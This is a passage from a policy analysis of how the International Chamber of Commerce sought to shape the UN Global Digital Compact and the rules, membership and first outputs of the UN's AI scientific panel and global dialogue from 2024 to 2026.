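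Rev.2 had reaffirmed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches" to internet governance. In UN usage, "multilateral" means between states. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.2 Matrix* (2024) objected on 1 July that the paragraph did not fit the compact's own multistakeholder principle. It proposed wording that named governments, the private sector and civil society in their respective roles. Ten days later, the co-facilitators had removed "multilateral" and listed these groups and several others. The adopted text goes further and calls internet governance "global and multi-stakeholder in nature".

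The new wording resembles the Internet Society's public request, which is a better match than any that can be shown for the ICC. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because civil society groups were pressing on the same subject and a delegation could have proposed similar language independently, especially since naming these groups was familiar UN wording that had appeared elsewhere in the drafts.

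The same problem affects every claim based on timing. States, companies and civil society all commented on a draft within the same few weeks, and the co-facilitators then issued a new one without recording whose comment led to which change. If the ICC asked for something in May and it appeared in June, another party's comment could have led to the change. The ICC also sent its input to like-minded missions, which already shared many of its views and might have made the same requests anyway. Timing can't establish who was responsible for a change, but it can rule influence out. CCIA asked for stakeholder participation in the dialogue in August, for example, but Rev.3 had already included it in July.

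Other organisations also saw their own influence in the text. ICANN wrote that the zero draft showed that its voice and the technical community's "were heard", citing among other things the absence of the Digital Cooperation Forum that Guterres had proposed. The ICC could have cited the same omission, since respondents to its survey had also wanted to strengthen existing venues. ICANN at least listed specific results. The ICC's claim would be much stronger if it published its input, so that distinctive phrases could be compared with the next draft, or if a co-facilitator or delegation credited it with a change.

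Some of the results also went against the ICC's known aims. In 2022, its main request on AI was that states recognise work on common principles such as the OECD's. From the zero draft onward, every draft recognises AI efforts outside the UN in general terms, but the AI section never mentions the OECD. The only AI principles it names are UNESCO's, which were already in the zero draft.

States created both the AI panel and the dialogue and placed them inside the UN. The ICC may have helped make them less intrusive and more open to business, but it had spent years arguing for existing forums instead. Suto told members that the negotiations had "signalled the UN's increased involvement in digital policy", and she warned that geopolitical tensions were strengthening those who wanted governments to handle digital issues among themselves. The rules for the panel and the dialogue were still undecided.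 Member states began negotiating them in January 2025, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

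## The ICC's proposals for running the panel and dialogue, and what the UN set up

When world leaders adopted the compact in September 2024, they agreed to create the AI panel and the dialogue but left the rules on their membership, mandate and procedure, which the UN calls "modalities", to a later resolution. Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the negotiations on that resolution and published a zero draft on 19 March 2025. In April the ICC went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, in its most detailed known text on the two mechanisms.

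The ICC didn't object to the panel or the dialogue. It had argued against new UN entities for years, but states had already decided to create these two, so it focused on what they would do and who could take part. Outside groups had few chances to make such points in person. The UN's official timeline, *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, lists one consultation and one briefing for stakeholders, compared with about a dozen consultations and readings for states.

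### What the ICC wanted from the panel

The zero draft divided the panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 people to oversee all the panel's work. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to that work, with seats shared equally among the UN's regional groups. The ICC welcomed the small size of the Expert Committee, which it thought could keep up with the technology.

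The ICC was most concerned about whether the panel would do research. The co-facilitators wanted the panel to produce assessments partly by "undertaking analysis", but the ICC asked for a clear statement that it would do no new research. It wanted the panel instead to "synthesize, distil and collate" information from bodies such as the OECD and the AI safety institutes, which are government organisations that test advanced systems. This would make the panel quicker and cheaper to run, and less likely to contradict other official bodies. The ICC itself raised the risk of contradiction when it asked how the panel would deal with the EU's own scientific panel on AI.

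A panel limited to existing research depends on what others have chosen to study. Industry pays for much of the research on AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that this favours commercial applications over work on how AI affects society. The panel could point out such a gap but could not do the missing research itself.

The ICC also wanted the panel to include scientists from companies and to accept nominations from all groups. It wanted both the panel and the dialogue to consider intellectual property rights, which it called "crucial" for discussing AI's risks and impacts, but it didn't explain which intellectual property issues they should examine. Its network probably has competing interests on this subject, since some companies train AI models on copyrighted works and others own the copyrights.

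Under the zero draft, the panel would identify "capacity building gaps and model biases". The ICC asked what "model biases" meant and proposed that the panel identify knowledge gaps, other challenges and "proposed solutions". The last item fits badly with the ICC's other suggestions. The ICC may have meant solutions others had already put forward, but choosing which to report is closer to policy advice than identifying biases is.

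### Why the dialogue's description mattered

The zero draft described the dialogue as an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". The ICC warned that this wording could suggest two separate sets of discussions, and asked the co-facilitators to return to the compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders".

If the mandate had included both adjectives, a future chair could have let governments agree on conclusions in one meeting while companies and civil society gave speeches in another. States had negotiated the compact in much the same way. The compact's phrase puts everyone in the same dialogue but doesn't guarantee them equal influence.

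The ICC also supported non-binding outcomes, so that participants could share experience without "becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Non-binding outcomes suit the ICC because it has no vote in such negotiations.

The ICC's last major question was whether the dialogue would complement or replace the AI summits, a series that the United Kingdom began in 2023 and South Korea, France and India continued. The ICC also wanted the dialogue to work with initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's, while the zero draft mentioned only UN initiatives.

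### What the Assembly adopted

The co-facilitators issued four revisions. The first, on 15 May, replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a separate appointment committee would have chosen the members, but negotiators dropped that committee. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The table compares the ICC's requests with the zero draft and with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

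| ICC's position, April 2025 | Zero draft, March 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, agile panel | 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General; 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | One panel of 40, recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly |
| Synthesis only, no new research | Assessments that include "undertaking analysis"; annual report on research trends | "Synthesizing and analysing existing research" |
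| Use of work by the OECD and AI safety institutes | Names neither | Names neither; panel may consult outside experts informally |
| Scientists from companies | No rule for or against | No rule for or against; at most two members with the same affiliation |
| Nominations from all groups | States, stakeholders and expert networks nominate the 20 experts; no procedure for nominating the advisers | Open call, with "due consideration" for states' nominations |
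| Disclosure of interests (welcomed) | At nomination | At nomination and throughout the term |
| Attention to intellectual property | None | None |
| Dialogue for "governments and all relevant stakeholders" | "Intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" | "Involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" |
| Non-binding outcomes | Co-chairs' summary | Co-chairs' summary; in 2027, also "common understandings" agreed by states |
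| Links with initiatives outside the UN | UN initiatives only | Existing UN and multistakeholder mechanisms, for capacity-building only |
| Clarity about the AI summits | None | None |

The resolution matches the ICC's requests most closely on existing research and on the description of the dialogue, but others wanted these things too. CCIA (2025) also asked for the panel to build on existing research, and states had already agreed on the dialogue's description in the compact. At the adoption, the EU said it had consistently prioritised the dialogue's multistakeholder nature, according to the UN record of the meeting. The text does not reflect the ICC's more original requests, on intellectual property, the safety institutes and the summits.

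The Assembly also kept a separate track for governments. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in 2027, must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on common understandings about priorities for governing AI. They must take other stakeholders' contributions into account, but the agreement will be between states. It won't be binding, but reaching it will involve the kind of negotiation over text that the ICC had hoped to avoid. Although the ICC got the description it wanted for the dialogue, companies may still be excluded from negotiating the dialogue's most important product.

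The UN gave more support to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the ICC had preferred all along. In 2022 the ICC had asked states to commit to renewing the IGF's mandate, and in December 2025 the General Assembly made the forum permanent, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

### The panel's members

The UN took applications for the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received over 2,600 from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Guterres chose 40 candidates. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked the Assembly for a recorded vote on them instead of the usual approval by consensus. It called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle technology, although neither mechanism has the power to regulate.

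The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to a state-owned bank and other Russian institutions.

The short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* show that seven of the 40 hold senior posts at companies:

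- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.
- Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for "Human-Centric AI".
- Román Orús is co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, and a physics professor.
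- Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS.

At least four other members have founded or co-founded technology businesses, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. The biographies don't cover shareholdings, consulting or research grants, so many more members could have financial ties to the industry.

The panel includes company scientists, as the ICC wanted, though perhaps not quite the ones it had argued for. The ICC had said that many breakthroughs come from the private sector and that the panel needed the people "involved in this work". Google DeepMind and Meta develop leading models, but no member's biography mentions OpenAI or Anthropic, and several company members work on applications of AI.

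### Should company scientists be on the panel?

The argument from expertise is a good one. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced ones. People who have built such systems can tell when a published result is misleading or a proposed test is impractical, which a panel of academics might miss.

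But the panel could get much of this knowledge by consulting company scientists as outside experts, which the resolution allows. Members also help decide the report's conclusions, and may have to judge the products of the company that pays them. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. He recalls that governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be from states, but widely agreed that it should be protected from big technology companies. He doubts the panel can be protected when four members come from large American firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing their employees' research.

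The ICC's response does not clearly distinguish between a scientist employed by a company and a delegate who represents business. It welcomed the rule that members serve in a personal capacity, but it also wanted "representatives of the private sector". CCIA was more direct and called it essential to include "representatives from industry". The UN's rules don't allow members to formally represent an industry, and members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

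The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and to keep doing so if appointed. The ICC thought a similar rule in the zero draft "ensures the impartial work of the Panel". Disclosure alone can't ensure that, because someone still has to decide whether, for example, a member may draft a passage about their employer's products. The resolution doesn't provide for such decisions or require the UN to publish the declarations.

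Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, compared this with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI panel had published no individual declarations by July 2026. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was no evidence of capture, and called for public declarations, a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside. (Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.)

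The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a separate advisory council for industry and a maximum of three experts with industry ties in each working group. The cap would keep industry expertise while making it harder for company scientists to dominate a chapter.

Seven company scientists among 40 members can't dictate the panel's conclusions, and removing them wouldn't end its dependence on companies. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The ICC's ban on new research makes this problem harder to avoid. There is a reasonable case for having some company scientists on the panel, but a weak one for keeping their declarations private.

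### The first report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Its members then had about three months to write a report. They wrote it over one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online. They released it on 1 July, days before the first dialogue, and called it preliminary.

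The panel found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Over a billion people used conversational AI every week, but the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. The panel also warned that no reliable methods existed for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Bengio said in the press release that science could not guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

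The ICC had argued earlier that existing initiatives already do what is needed. The panel counted dozens of governance instruments in use, but called them fragmented and wrote that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". The ICC also worries about fragmentation, but has shown less interest in whether the existing instruments work. The panel's finding is a reason to doubt that promoting them more widely would be enough.

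The panel's work shows little sign of the OECD links the ICC wanted. The panel's report lists rapporteurs from the UN's telecommunications, culture, human rights and industrial development agencies, among others, but none from the OECD. The panel's money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. The Assembly had also encouraged companies to contribute, on condition that the UN made the contributions public, but no company appears among the donors.

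### Geneva and the business statement

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. Over 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Business groups had asked for a prominent role. CCIA (2026) wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments", and USCIB (2026) asked for a "credible and inclusive multistakeholder forum". Both American organisations submitted their comments after the US government had voted against the panel and condemned the dialogue. The OECD (2026) also sent comments and offered to help make different approaches to AI governance compatible.

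The ICC coordinated a joint statement from business, published on the opening day. The ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) is mostly about getting more people and firms to use AI. It asks governments to:

- invest in energy, broadband and data centres, especially in developing countries;
- improve access to data and computing power, and let data flow across borders;
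- train people to use AI;
- support local start-ups, small firms and researchers;
- adopt flexible, risk-based rules that are compatible between countries;
- work with business and researchers on safety testing, transparency and redress for users;
- put public-private partnerships at the centre of these efforts.

The statement's most specific request on regulation is that legal duties fall on whoever is "best placed to identify and manage a given risk". This would spread responsibility along the chain from a model's developer to the business that uses it. The approach is sensible in principle, but companies at each point have an incentive to argue that someone else is better placed. The statement doesn't propose a way to settle such disputes.

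It also leaves out most of what the ICC asked for in April 2025. It doesn't mention the panel or the summits, and it mentions intellectual property only as something that data policies should protect. The ICC and its partners encouraged using the dialogue to collect practical examples and identify barriers to adoption, which is roughly the modest, non-binding role the ICC had supported.

The business statement's signatories wrote that access to technology "alone is not enough", and the co-chairs of the dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reached a similar conclusion in their summary. The co-chairs also reported calls for developing countries to be able to "develop, shape and govern" AI, according to CADE. The business statement would help those countries build and use AI, but it offers much less on governing it.

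The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw some convergence on AI's promise and on the divides between countries, but acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the dialogue as one of several forums, along with the G7, the OECD and the AI summits. The answer to the ICC's question so far is that the dialogue has joined the summits without replacing them, so companies that want to follow the whole debate have one more meeting to attend.

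### Preparations for 2027

The second dialogue will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel has begun publishing short briefs on particular topics.

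The new co-chairs must organise the consultations on common understandings, and in mid-November they were still working out a roadmap. Whatever states agree will feed into a review of the whole compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue in their present form.
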